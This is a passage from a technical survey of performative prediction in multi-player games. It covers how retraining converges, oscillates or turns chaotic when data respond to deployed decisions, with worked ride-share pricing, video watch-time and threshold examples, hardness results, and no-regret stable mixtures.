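The first term is the number of samples needed to approach the equilibrium, and it grows slowly as the target gets stricter. The second is the number needed to average out the noise, and it dominates when $\epsilon$ is small. Getting ten times closer then requires about 100 times as many samples, because $\epsilon$ is a squared distance. Ordinary learning from fixed data has the same dependence on $\epsilon$, so performative feedback only multiplies the number of samples by $1/(1-\rho)^2$.

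That factor is 1.6 at $\rho=0.2$ and 2.8 at $\rho=0.4$. Narang and colleagues state the result for $\rho<\tfrac12$, where the factor stays below 4, although the one-step bound it relies on needs only $\rho<1$. Extending the formula to $\rho=0.632$ would give a factor of 7.4. These factors are also worst cases. In the running example, feedback slightly reduces the fluctuation. With $\eta=0.1$, the standard deviation is 20 cents, and it would be 23 cents if demand did not respond to price.

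### Deploying after every update or after many

The stochastic gradient method above deploys a new decision after every data point, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call greedy deployment. In lazy deployment, a learner updates its model on many data points before deploying it. They analysed both for one learner with $\rho<1$.

The error after $k$ deployments is of order $1/k$ under greedy deployment. Under lazy deployment it is of order $1/k^a$ for any $a>0$ the learner chooses, if the learner collects about $k^{1.1a}$ data points between deployments $k$ and $k+1$. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to one ten-thousandth takes 10,000 deployments and 10,000 data points with greedy deployment, compared with 100 deployments and roughly 800,000 data points with lazy deployment and $a=2$.

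The choice therefore depends on whether data or deployments are scarcer. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that large production systems often have plenty of data but are difficult to redeploy, which favours lazy deployment. A ride-share firm that gets one demand figure per day is better off adjusting its price daily. Their experiments on synthetic data and simulated strategic classification support using greedy deployment when feedback is weak and lazy deployment when it is strong.

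Lazy deployment has another advantage when the loss isn't convex, as with neural networks. In that case, a learner can usually reach only a point where the gradient on its own data is close to zero. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) shows that greedy deployment may leave an error proportional to the sensitivity, while lazy deployment with long gaps between deployments leaves an error proportional to the sensitivity squared, which is much smaller when sensitivity is low.

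With several players, lazy deployment keeps a player's data fixed during a long collection period only if the other players also keep their decisions fixed, a condition the one-learner analysis doesn't cover. If firm 2 changes its price every day, firm 1's data keep shifting however long firm 1 waits.

### Shared constraints and players who see only their neighbours

The methods so far let each player choose freely within its own range. *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Yan and Cao, 2024) adds constraints that all the players must satisfy together, such as the capacity of a road. The players also communicate only with neighbours, so no player sees everyone's decisions.

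For example, suppose a regulator requires that the two ride-share mark-ups add up to at most $14. Without the rule, each would settle at $8.33. At $7 each, a firm would estimate from its current data that adding another dollar would lower its loss by $1,600 a day. A charge of $1,600 a day per dollar of mark-up would offset this gain, so $7 each is the stable equilibrium under the constraint.

Yan and Cao's algorithm finds the decisions and the charge together. Each player keeps its own decision, an estimate of every other player's decision and an estimate of the charge. In every round it does the following:

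1. It exchanges these numbers with its neighbours and averages the estimates.
2. It deploys its decision and draws one data point.
3. It takes a gradient step on its own loss plus the charge for its use of the shared resource.
4. It raises the charge if it is using too much of the resource and lowers it otherwise.

After $T$ rounds, the cumulative regret (the extra loss compared with the stable decisions) and the cumulative constraint violation are both of order $T^{3/4}$. Their averages per round therefore fall as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. These rates are the same without performative feedback.

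Their contraction test replaces $\gamma_i$ with a sensitivity $\varepsilon_i$ and weights $p_{ij}$, which add up to 1 for each player and describe how its exposure is divided among the players. With $L_i$ as a smoothness constant for player $i$'s loss, the test is

$$\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\sum_i L_i^2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,\max_j p_{ij}}<1.$$

When $n$ identical players all have equal influence, this reduces to the one-learner condition $L\varepsilon/\alpha<1$. The factor $\sqrt n$ disappears because using these weights means assuming that a player's total exposure stays the same as others join. It returns in the ring, where all of a player's exposure comes from one neighbour. Any system that passes this test also passes the older test $\rho<1$, because $\varepsilon_i\sqrt{\max_jp_{ij}}$ is an upper bound on $\gamma_i$, so the new test isn't sharper. The convergence proof for the algorithm also needs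 a stricter condition, $\sum_iL_i\varepsilon_i\max_j\sqrt{p_{ij}}<\alpha$, which tightens as the number of players grows, even when influence is evenly spread.

Yan and Cao also give what they describe as the first bound on the distance between the stable and Nash equilibria of such games. The bound grows with each player's influence on its own data and is zero when the data don't respond to decisions. They simulated five firms selling one product in three markets with limited capacity. At all three feedback strengths tested, the algorithm ended within about 10% of the Nash equilibrium, with similar revenue. The simulation used only moderate feedback, so it doesn't establish that the gap is small in general. In the examples of Miller and colleagues, the gap can be much larger.

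### Players who want to agree

Cooperation can make retraining converge when it would not if the players acted independently. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) considers players who look for one common decision that suits all their populations, such as regional email servers training a shared spam filter. Each server's users respond only to the filter their own server deploys.

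Suppose two servers each estimate an average, and user responses move one server's data by 1.2 per unit of its decision and the other's by 0.4. If the servers retrain independently, the first diverges because each round multiplies its distance from equilibrium by 1.2. In this case $r(\Gamma)$ is 1.2, the larger of the two sensitivities. If the servers instead agree on a common decision, the average of their data moves by only 0.8 per unit of that decision, so retraining converges. With $\bar\gamma$ as the average sensitivity and $\beta$ as a common smoothness constant, Li and colleagues prove that a unique stable decision exists if $\beta\bar\gamma/\alpha<1$. This threshold is tight, because at or above it there are systems in which retraining diverges.

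In their algorithm, each player averages its decision with those of its neighbours, then takes a gradient step on one data point of its own. Over $t$ rounds, the squared distance from the stable decision falls in proportion to $1/t$, and the squared disagreement between players falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. A poorly connected network slows progress in the early rounds, but eventually $n$ players reduce the effect of noise as much as one player with $n$ data points per round would.

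Li and colleagues tested this with 25 simulated players in a ring. With an average sensitivity of 0.9, the players converged, but a player with a sensitivity of 1.01 diverged when cut off from the network. At average sensitivities of 1.01 and above, the whole network diverged. They also used a public dataset of 4,601 emails to simulate 25 mail servers, with senders who adapted to the filter. The filter became less accurate as the senders' sensitivity rose, but it stayed more accurate than one trained without accounting for their response. These results suit branches of one organisation or hospitals that share a model. Competing firms have no reason to adopt a common price, and competition law may forbid them from coordinating on one.

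### Measuring sensitivity through gradients

Every test needs numbers that may be hard to obtain. The number of samples needed to estimate a Wasserstein distance grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The constant $\beta_i$ is 1 in the pricing game regardless of demand, but in a regression with changing features it depends on how large the features and errors can become, which the player may not know in advance.

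Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, propose to measure the product of the two directly. Their sensitivity $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the most that player $i$'s average gradient, evaluated at one fixed decision, changes per unit change in the deployed joint decision. The contraction proof only uses $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ to bound this change, so it works as before, and retraining converges if

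$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\hat\varepsilon_i^2}<\alpha.$$

With finite samples, the guarantee requires the left-hand side to be less than $\alpha/2$, and it holds with a probability that rises with the number of samples.

A player can estimate $\hat\varepsilon_i$ while it retrains. It computes its average gradient on the data from each of the last two rounds, using the same decision for both, and divides the difference by the distance between the joint decisions in those rounds. The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues keeps the largest ratio seen so far. If the losses are not curved enough, each player adds a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|x_i\|^2$ to its loss, with $\lambda$ just large enough to raise the curvature to 2.1 times the combined sensitivity.

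The experiments compared the algorithm with plain retraining and four other methods in three simulated games, with ten trials per setting. The table shows results from the weakest to the strongest feedback tested.

| Game | Measure | Zhong and colleagues | Plain retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasting platforms | combined error | 0.027 to 0.027 | 0.102 to 0.123 |
| 28 oil-exporting countries | total revenue (billion dollars) | 618 to 448 | 85 to 64 |
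| Uber and Lyft at 11 Boston locations | total revenue (dollars) | 228,348 to 214,854 | 207,515 to 49,624 |

Their algorithm settled within 5 rounds in the first game and within 10 in the other two. In the ride-share game, it earned $16,246 to $65,560 more than the best competing method, depending on how strong the feedback was.

The evidence for fast convergence is good, but the revenue comparison is harder to interpret because the penalty changes the equilibrium. In the two-firm example, plain retraining already converges, to a price of 8.33. The algorithm's penalty, with $\lambda=0.33$, would lower that price to 6.54. Each firm's expected loss, excluding the penalty, would fall from $-34.72$ to $-35.46$, which is lower than at the Nash equilibrium. This gain comes entirely from lower prices, since the stable price without the penalty was too high. Zhong and colleagues likewise attribute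 their ride-share result mainly to prices about 5% below those of the other methods. In the forecasting game, the error is identical at all four feedback strengths, which suggests that the penalty shrank the decisions until they hardly affected the data.

A penalty towards zero helps when players would otherwise choose values that are too large. It would hurt in the biased coin example, where the stable decision is already too small. The sensitivity estimate can also be too low, because the largest ratio seen so far can't exceed the true maximum, apart from sampling error. In the running example, the two firms would estimate a combined sensitivity of 0.54 in the first round and 0.59 after the second, when the true value is 0.63. The factor of 2.1 leaves room for such errors, but not for a much stronger response to decisions the players haven't yet tried. Farina and Perdomo avoid needing any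 of these constants by averaging over deployed models, but the stability they get is weaker.

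## Recognising oscillation, chaos and hard-to-find equilibria

If a contraction test fails, retraining may or may not settle. When retraining doesn't settle, the record of past decisions usually gives a good idea of why. Retraining can overshoot or reinforce itself, the updates can become chaotic, or there may be no stable point to reach. Smaller steps fix overshooting and can prevent chaos, but they don't help when retraining reinforces itself or no stable point exists. Even when a stable point exists, it can be hard for any algorithm to find.

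### Reading the log

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how much a short log can reveal when outcomes respond linearly to predictions. Suppose that deploying $x$ produces an average outcome of $b+mx$, where $b$ doesn't depend on the prediction. Retraining under squared error gives $x^{t+1}=b+mx^t$, and subtracting one round from the next gives

$$x^{t+2}-x^{t+1}=m\,(x^{t+1}-x^t).$$

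The ratio of each change to the previous one is therefore $m$. In the traffic example, the forecasts were 20, 35 and 27.5, so the changes were 15 and $-7.5$, which gives $m=-0.5$. The service can then calculate $b=35+0.5\times20=45$ and the stable forecast $b/(1-m)=30$. It could have jumped to 30 after three forecasts. The calculation works even when retraining diverges.

| Failure | Successive changes in the log | Effect of smaller steps |
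|---|---|---|
| Overshooting | alternate in sign and grow | retraining converges |
| Self-reinforcement | keep the same sign and grow | growth slows but continues |
| No stable point | alternate without dying out | the swing shrinks but never ends |
| Chaos | no constant ratio and no repeating cycle | retraining converges if the steps are small enough |

The method assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. Hardt notes that if $b$ or $m$ drifts, the ratio no longer equals $m$. Noise also distorts the ratio, especially near an equilibrium, where the real changes are small. Decisions that only fluctuate at random around a fixed value give a fitted ratio of about $-0.5$, so a moderately negative ratio is weak evidence of feedback.

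### Overshooting

Suppose that passengers in the running example become more sensitive to price. A firm now loses 900 rides a day for each dollar it adds, and gains 400 for each dollar its rival adds. One round of retraining is

$$x_1^{t+1}=10-0.9x_1^t+0.4x_2^t,\qquad x_2^{t+1}=10-0.9x_2^t+0.4x_1^t,$$

and the stable mark-up is $10/1.5=6.67$ dollars. If both firms start at the same price, their prices stay equal and the distance from 6.67 halves every round. If they start at 7 and 6, the prices move apart.

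| Round | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 6.10 | 7.40 | −1.30 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 7.47 | 5.78 | 1.69 | 6.63 |
| 3 | 5.59 | 7.79 | −2.20 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 8.08 | 5.23 | 2.86 | 6.66 |

The gap between the prices changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.3 each round, while the average price converges. An analyst who tracked only the average, or the total number of rides, would think the market was settling. Prices that start equal do converge, but a starting difference of one cent grows to more than a dollar in 18 rounds.

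The growth stops when prices reach their limits. After about ten rounds the lower mark-up hits zero, and the firms approach a cycle in which one charges 16.67 dollars and has no passengers while the other sells 16,670 rides a day at cost. They swap places each round, and neither earns anything above its costs.

Moving only halfway to the retrained price cures this. From 7 and 6, the prices go to 6.55 and 6.70, and then to 6.67 and 6.65. In general, moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way changes the ratio from $m$ to

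$$1-\eta(1-m).$$

If $m$ is below 1, a small enough $\eta$ brings this between $-1$ and 1, however negative $m$ is. Here the gap has $m=-1.3$, so any $\eta$ below 0.87 works. The stable price stays the same, because a firm already at its retrained price doesn't move. The error still shrinks if only firm 1 moves halfway and firm 2 retrains fully, but only by about 2% a round.

The firms could also calculate the stable price from the log. With several linked decisions, the number $m$ becomes a matrix $M$, and Hardt shows that enough independent changes identify all of $M$. The firms can recover the $-0.9$ and the $0.4$ from four rounds of prices in the table. But if they start at equal prices, they always make identical changes, so they can recover only the ratio of $-0.5$ from the log and not the unstable $-1.3$.

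Perdomo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a credit-scoring simulation with 18,357 records of loan applicants. They assumed that applicants adjust three features, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the classifier puts on them. Retraining converged within a few rounds when this response was weak and failed to converge when it was strong. In a version with two features, the classifier oscillated. Only the weakest response they tried met the condition $\rho<1$, so the condition was stricter than necessary here. The applicant data were real but the response was invented, so the simulation doesn't show how often lenders face this problem.

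### Self-reinforcement

Suppose a video platform predicts each video's total watch time in thousands of hours and promotes the videos with high predictions. A prediction of $x$ leads to a watch time of $10+1.2x$. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and each change is 1.2 times the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues used an example of the same form to show that retraining can diverge to infinity.

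Changing the step size doesn't stop the predictions from growing. Moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way changes the ratio to $1+0.2\eta$, which is above 1 for every positive $\eta$. Half steps give 5, 10.5 and 16.55, so the predictions grow more slowly but still without limit. The only stable point is $10/(1-1.2)=-50$, an impossible watch time, and every step from a positive prediction leads away from it.

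In practice something limits the growth, and the log can then look like successful convergence. If no video can exceed 100 thousand hours of watch time, the prediction rises to 100 and stays there, matching the actual watch time exactly. The prediction for a better video, whose watch time is $20+1.2x$, also ends at 100, so the predictions no longer distinguish the two videos.

Retraining can diverge when several players retrain together, even if it would converge for each of them alone. Suppose two platforms promote the same video, and its watch time is $10+0.6x_1+0.6x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the platforms' predictions. If one platform kept its prediction fixed, the other's retraining would converge. When both retrain, each change in their common prediction is 1.2 times the previous one.

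Hardt's remedy is to change the loss instead of the step size. Adding a penalty $\delta x^2$ to the squared error gives

$$x^{t+1}=\frac{b+mx^t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $|m|<1+\delta$. With $\delta=0.5$, the prediction for the first video settles at 33.3 and the prediction for the better one at 66.7. These are poor forecasts, since the first video's watch time is then 50, but they rank the videos correctly. Hardt argues that retraining, suitably controlled, recovers the ranking by the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much larger. For a platform that needs only a ranking, Hardt also proves that rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round works for any positive feedback, as long as it is equally strong for every video.

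One can calculate the stable point of the original problem from the penalised predictions, but this is of little use when $m$ is above 1. In the example, it gives $-50$ for the first video and $-100$ for the better one, which reverses the ranking. The penalised ranking can also be wrong if promotion affects some videos more than others. Suppose one video has $b=10$ and $m=1.2$, and another has $b=12$ and $m=0.6$. With $\delta=0.5$, their predictions settle at 33.3 and 13.3, so the model ranks the first video higher because it gains more from promotion. Anagnostides and colleagues are more sceptical of penalties in general and warn that they can remove the equilibria that matter.

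### No stable point

In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is low and 0 when it is above one half, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The resulting log resembles one produced by overshooting between the limits of the allowed range, as when the two ride-share firms keep swapping places. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by retraining in smaller steps.

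With half steps, the forecast in the threshold example eventually alternates between $1/3$ and $2/3$. With steps of one tenth, it alternates between 0.47 and 0.53. The forecast barely moves, but the outcome still jumps between 0 and 1 every round, and the squared error stays near 0.25. When overshooting causes the oscillation, small enough steps make the outcome settle as well.

A very steep response can look like a jump until the steps are small enough. Suppose the average outcome falls from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.55, perhaps because different people react at slightly different cutoffs. The slope is $-10$, and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1, as before. But 0.5 is now a stable forecast, and retraining converges to it with steps below 0.18. For a true jump, no step is small enough for retraining to converge, and only a mixture of forecasts is stable, as Farina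 and Perdomo show.

### Chaos

Piliouras and Yu found more complicated behaviour in their regression game, where each forecast pushes the shared outcome in the opposite direction. The game's stable point is also its joint optimum, so the only question is whether the players reach it.

The players update the weights in their linear models by exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by a factor and then rescales the list so that it adds up to one again:

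$$x_{i,k}^{t+1}=\frac{x_{i,k}^{t}\,e^{-\eta g_{i,k}}}{\sum_l x_{i,l}^{t}\,e^{-\eta g_{i,l}}}.$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the slope of player $i$'s squared error with respect to its weight on feature $k$, measured on the current data, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The update increases a weight if doing so would reduce the error, and decreases it otherwise.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a fixed group of players and under some technical conditions, the weights converge to the stable point if all the learning rates are small enough. They also prove that, with two features and a learning rate shared by all players, the system can be chaotic if that rate is fixed and the players' total influence $L=\sum_j\lambda_j$ is large enough.

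To see why, suppose that all the players start with the same model, and let $p$ be their weight on the first feature. They then always agree, and the whole system reduces to one number:

$$p^{t+1}=\frac{p^t}{p^t+(1-p^t)\,e^{a(p^t-v)}},$$

where $v$ is the stable weight and $a$ is proportional to $\eta(1+L)$. If $p$ is above $v$ it falls, and if it is below $v$ it rises. A larger $a$ makes the correction stronger.

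Adding players can destabilise a system even when nobody's learning rate has changed, because of the factor $1+L$. When a player raises its forecast by one unit, its error changes by one unit directly. If all the players do the same, the outcome also falls by $L$ units, so each player's error changes by $1+L$ units. Each player is therefore correcting for an error that the whole group's corrections will change, and each additional player increases the overshoot.

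In the simulations of Piliouras and Yu, the stable weight is 0.7 and $a=20\eta(1+L)$. Near the stable point, each round multiplies the error by

$$1-0.21a.$$

Suppose that every player has an influence of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. With eight players the factor is $-0.89$, so small errors die out. With nine it is $-1.10$, so they grow. With fourteen it is $-2.15$, a case that Piliouras and Yu found to be chaotic. Starting from 0.20, the weight's next nine values are 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965, 0.340, 0.991 and 0.591.

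The later values alternate between high and low, as in overshooting, but the size of the swing keeps changing. The weights have to stay between 0 and 1, so they can't diverge, and each overshoot is followed by a correction from a different point. In the simulations, the players' squared error was just as irregular. Both the chaos and the convergence at lower learning rates persisted when the players estimated their gradients from small samples.

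The theorem uses Li–Yorke chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points. Any two paths from this set must come arbitrarily close to each other again and again, but also keep separating by at least some fixed distance. Two logs that nearly agree today can therefore differ widely later. An uncountable set can be so small that a random starting point would almost never land in it, so the definition doesn't require most starting points to behave this way. The simulations are better evidence that ordinary starting points can lead to irregular paths.

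Lowering the learning rate to 0.03 would bring the factor for fourteen players back to $-0.89$. But the safe rate depends on how many players there are and how much influence they have, and a single player may know neither. Piliouras and Yu's theorem shows that any fixed learning rate, however small, leads to chaos when total influence is high enough.

### When no algorithm is fast

Retraining may fail because it is a poor algorithm, as in the overshooting example, where solving two linear equations gives the stable price directly. But Anagnostides and colleagues showed that, for one learner, a better algorithm probably doesn't always exist once the feedback constant $\rho$ is slightly above 1.

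Their result uses a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Solving one is like looking for a room with no exit in a building where every room has at most one entrance and at most one exit. A walk that starts in a room with an exit but no entrance must eventually reach a room with no exit. But the number of rooms can double with each variable in the problem, and the walk may pass through most of them. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete, and researchers think it unlikely that any algorithm can do this in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the game.

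Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete too. Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted error, measured by how much the learner could still gain on its current data according to the slope of its loss. The problem is already hard for some systems with

$$\rho\le1+\frac{\epsilon}{0.0147}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$, $\rho$ is at most 1.07. The hard cases use the squared-error loss $\tfrac12\|x-z\|^2$ and data that shift linearly with the decision.

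The difficulty comes from the limits on the decisions, since linear equations alone are easy to solve. In the hard cases, each of the $d$ numbers in $x$ has to stay between 0 and 1, and at a stable point each could be 0, 1 or in between. If we knew which of the three applied to each number, we would only have to solve linear equations, but with 20 numbers there are already about 3.5 billion combinations.

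The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to find a point in this range where a given linear function $F$ satisfies the same conditions as a gradient at a minimum. It then constructs a learning problem in which deploying $x$ produces data at

$$z=x-\lambda F(x),$$

with a small positive $\lambda$. The learner's gradient on this data is $x-z=\lambda F(x)$, so its stable points are exactly the solutions of the hard problem. Making $\lambda$ smaller brings $\rho$ closer to 1 without moving the solutions. However, the data then become almost a copy of the learner's own decision, so it takes more precision to locate a solution.

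A second result bounds the number of deployments rather than computing time. If the response can be nonlinear, any algorithm that learns only by deploying a decision and retraining on the resulting data needs exponentially many rounds in $d$. This holds even if the permitted error is a fixed constant, and it requires no unproved assumption about PPAD. If the response is linear and there is no noise, $d+1$ suitably chosen deployments are enough to determine it, and the remaining difficulty is computation.

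There is a narrow band between the easy and hard cases where retraining may fail but other algorithms are still efficient. For example, at $\rho=1$ the data may be at $z=-x$, and retraining then alternates between $x$ and $-x$ forever. But each round shows which side of the current decision the stable point is on, so an algorithm can rule out part of the range every time. The table leaves out constant factors.

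| Feedback constant | Finding a point that is stable to within $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| $\rho<1$ | retraining converges |
| $\rho=1$ | retraining can cycle, but other algorithms are fast |
| above 1 by up to about $\epsilon^4$ | time grows as a power of $d$ and of the number of digits of accuracy |
| above 1 by up to a small multiple of $\epsilon$ | time grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ |
| above 1 by a larger multiple of $\epsilon$ | PPAD-complete |

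At an accuracy of 0.01, $\epsilon^4$ is one hundred-millionth, so few real systems would fall in the fastest part of this band.

These statements describe the hardest systems at each value of $\rho$, and many systems with $\rho$ far above 1 are easy. The overshooting example has $\rho=1.39$, and half steps solve it in a few rounds. Small steps work there because the data move against the decisions, whereas in the hard cases the data follow the decisions almost one for one.

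Anagnostides and colleagues state their results for a single learner, but the hardness also applies to games. In their hard cases, one learner that chooses $d$ numbers has the same stable points as a game in which $d$ players choose one number each. The spectral radius $r(\Gamma)$ of that game is also only slightly above 1.

### Losses from noisy data near the threshold

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a different kind of lower bound, on the losses players suffer while they learn. They construct a family of games with $r(\Gamma)=1+\varepsilon$ in which the players don't know the sign of a shift of size $\Delta$ in the data. The equilibrium lies at a distance $\Delta/\varepsilon$ from zero, and the sign determines the direction.

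The data are so noisy, with a variance of $8\Delta^2/\varepsilon$, that the players can't reliably tell the two cases apart for the first $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds. Whenever their joint decision is on the wrong side of zero, their combined loss is at least $\Delta^2/2$ higher than at the equilibrium. No learning rule can avoid this, even if the players share their data, so their expected total extra loss grows in proportion to time over those rounds.

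The guarantee applies only to this family of games, and only for a short time. It lasts five rounds when $r(\Gamma)=1.1$ and one round when $r(\Gamma)=1.3$, the value in the overshooting example. Mahrous and Di Pietro say that some systems above the threshold may be learnable.

They present the bound as the counterpart of their result below the threshold, where total extra losses stay bounded however long retraining continues. But that result assumes players see exact averages, while the lower bound assumes very noisy data. With the same noise, the same calculation gives the same lower bound at $r(\Gamma)=1-\varepsilon$, because the two possible equilibria are just as far apart. The bound therefore measures how much noise adds to losses near the threshold, on either side. It doesn't show that learning suddenly becomes harder when $r(\Gamma)$ passes 1.

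## Stabilising the system by averaging over deployed models

Players who can't find a single stable decision can still reach a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among the decisions they have already deployed. Farina and Perdomo proved that this works for all distribution maps, including discontinuous ones, as long as each player learns with a no-regret algorithm. Finding a suitable mixture is also much easier than finding one stable decision, the problem that Anagnostides and colleagues identified as hard.

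### Regret and stable mixtures

Suppose the players have deployed the joint decisions $x^1,\dots,x^T$, and player $i$ has recorded one data point $z_i^t$ in each round. The player's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision on the same data:

$$R_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_i(x_i^t,z_i^t)-\min_{u\in\mathcal X_i}\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_i(u,z_i^t).$$

With a no-regret algorithm, $R_i(T)/T$ goes to zero on every sequence of data, even if each data point depends on the decision the player has just deployed.

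Now let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over joint decisions. It is a stable mixture, to within $\epsilon$, if every player $i$ and every fixed alternative $u$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{z_i\sim\mathcal D_i(x)}\,\ell_i(x_i,z_i)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{z_i\sim\mathcal D_i(x)}\,\ell_i(u,z_i)+\epsilon .$$

Both sides use the data that the mixture produces. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one joint decision and $\epsilon=0$, this is the definition of a performatively stable equilibrium.

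The theorem covers separable games with bounded losses. If every player runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the uniform mixture over the $T$ deployed joint decisions is stable to within $\max_iR_i(T)/T$, on average over the random data. In a single run, chance adds an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. The theorem doesn't involve the sensitivities $\gamma_i$ or any condition linking the players, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as more players join.

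### Why low regret is enough

Take one player $i$ and one alternative $u$. Let $\Delta^t=\ell_i(x_i^t,z_i^t)-\ell_i(u,z_i^t)$ be the amount by which $u$ would have done better on the data point from round $t$, and let $\bar\Delta^t$ be the average of this amount over the whole distribution $\mathcal D_i(x^t)$. The mixture is stable if the average of the $\bar\Delta^t$ is small for every $u$. It splits into two parts:

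$$\frac1T\sum_t\bar\Delta^t=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t(\bar\Delta^t-\Delta^t)}_{\text{luck}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\Delta^t}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The first part is the difference between a distribution and a single draw from it. The players choose $x^t$ before they see $z_i^t$, so given everything that happened before the draw, $\bar\Delta^t-\Delta^t$ is zero on average. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and its sum is also zero on average. Similarly, a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses breaks even on average, even if the bets depend on earlier tosses.

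The second part compares the player's decisions with $u$ on the recorded data, so it is at most $R_i(T)/T$. Neither part of the argument uses how $\mathcal D_i(x)$ changes with $x$. The same proof works when the data depend on the whole history of decisions.

### Training on the whole history

The simplest no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses is called follow-the-leader. In each round, the player deploys the decision that would have been best on all the data so far:

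$$x_i^{t+1}=\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal X_i}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_i(u,z_i^s).$$

Unlike in plain retraining, the player here fits its decision to its whole history instead of the latest batch, and at the end it draws one of its past decisions at random instead of keeping the last one.

Follow-the-leader has low regret because its decisions change less and less. If gradients are at most $G$ in size, one new data point can move the best decision on $t$ data points by at most $G/(\alpha t)$, which changes the loss by at most $G^2/(\alpha t)$. The regret is at most the sum of these changes, which grows only as $\log T$. A sharper version of this argument halves the bound, and the mixture is then stable to within

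$$\frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\cdot\frac{\log T+1}{T}.$$

If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, the player can use gradient descent with steps of size $D/(G\sqrt t)$, where $D$ is the width of its range of decisions. The mixture is then stable to within $\tfrac32GD/\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. For plain squared error and log loss, which are not strongly convex at every data point, Farina and Perdomo obtain a rate of order $d\log T/T$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, using a more elaborate algorithm.

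A player needs only its own $G$ and $D$ to set these steps. In Piliouras and Yu's regression game, by contrast, the safe fixed learning rate depends on the number of players and their total influence.

For a ride-share firm, follow-the-leader means setting the mark-up in dollars to the average of its past daily demand in thousands. In the overshooting example, plain retraining from mark-ups of 7 and 6 drove the two prices further and further apart. If both firms use their whole history, the mark-ups go to 6.10 and 7.40, then 6.79 and 6.59, and then 6.70 and 6.65, close to the stable 6.67. The update is

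$$x_i^{t+1}=x_i^t+\tfrac1t\,(z_i^t-x_i^t),$$

so the firms automatically take smaller and smaller steps.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning procedures prevent runaway feedback. This is true in the sense that players eventually have no reason to retrain, but their decisions can still reach the edge of their range. In the watch-time example, training on the whole history only slows the prediction's rise to the maximum of 100 thousand hours.

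### The threshold example

In the threshold example, plain retraining never settles, because the outcome is 1 for forecasts up to one half and 0 for higher ones. Under squared error, follow-the-leader forecasts the average of all past outcomes. Starting from a forecast of 0, it gives:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
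| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the forecast is $\tfrac12$ in odd rounds and $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2(t-1)}$ in even rounds, so the forecasts converge to $\tfrac12$ from above. From round 51 on, every forecast is within 0.01 of $\tfrac12$.

The outcomes keep jumping between 0 and 1, but that no longer gives the learner a reason to change. After 100 rounds, the learner's average squared error is 0.275. The best fixed forecast on the same outcomes is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.025. After 1,000 rounds it is stable to within 0.003.

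The error never reaches zero, because a learner that always forecast exactly one half would always see the outcome 1. Farina and Perdomo show that this limitation is general. When losses are convex, mixtures can come arbitrarily close to exact stability, but an exactly stable mixture may not exist.

Without convexity, even approximate stability can be impossible. In one counterexample, the outcome $z$ always equals the learner's decision $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss $1-(x-z)^2$ is lower the farther the decision is from the outcome. The learner's loss is always 1, but for any mixture of decisions, a fixed decision of either 0 or 1 would have had a loss at least $\tfrac14$ lower on the same data. Neural networks generally have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem gives no general guarantee for them.

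### Players judge alternatives on old data

A stable mixture only rules out improvements on data that already exist. In the running example with its original numbers, the only exactly stable mixture puts all its weight on the stable equilibrium, where both mark-ups are 8.33 dollars. Firm 1 can't find a better price using its recorded demand. But if it lowered its mark-up to 6.48 while firm 2 stayed at 8.33, its demand would rise and its expected loss would fall from $-34.72$ to $-37.81$. The mixture is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

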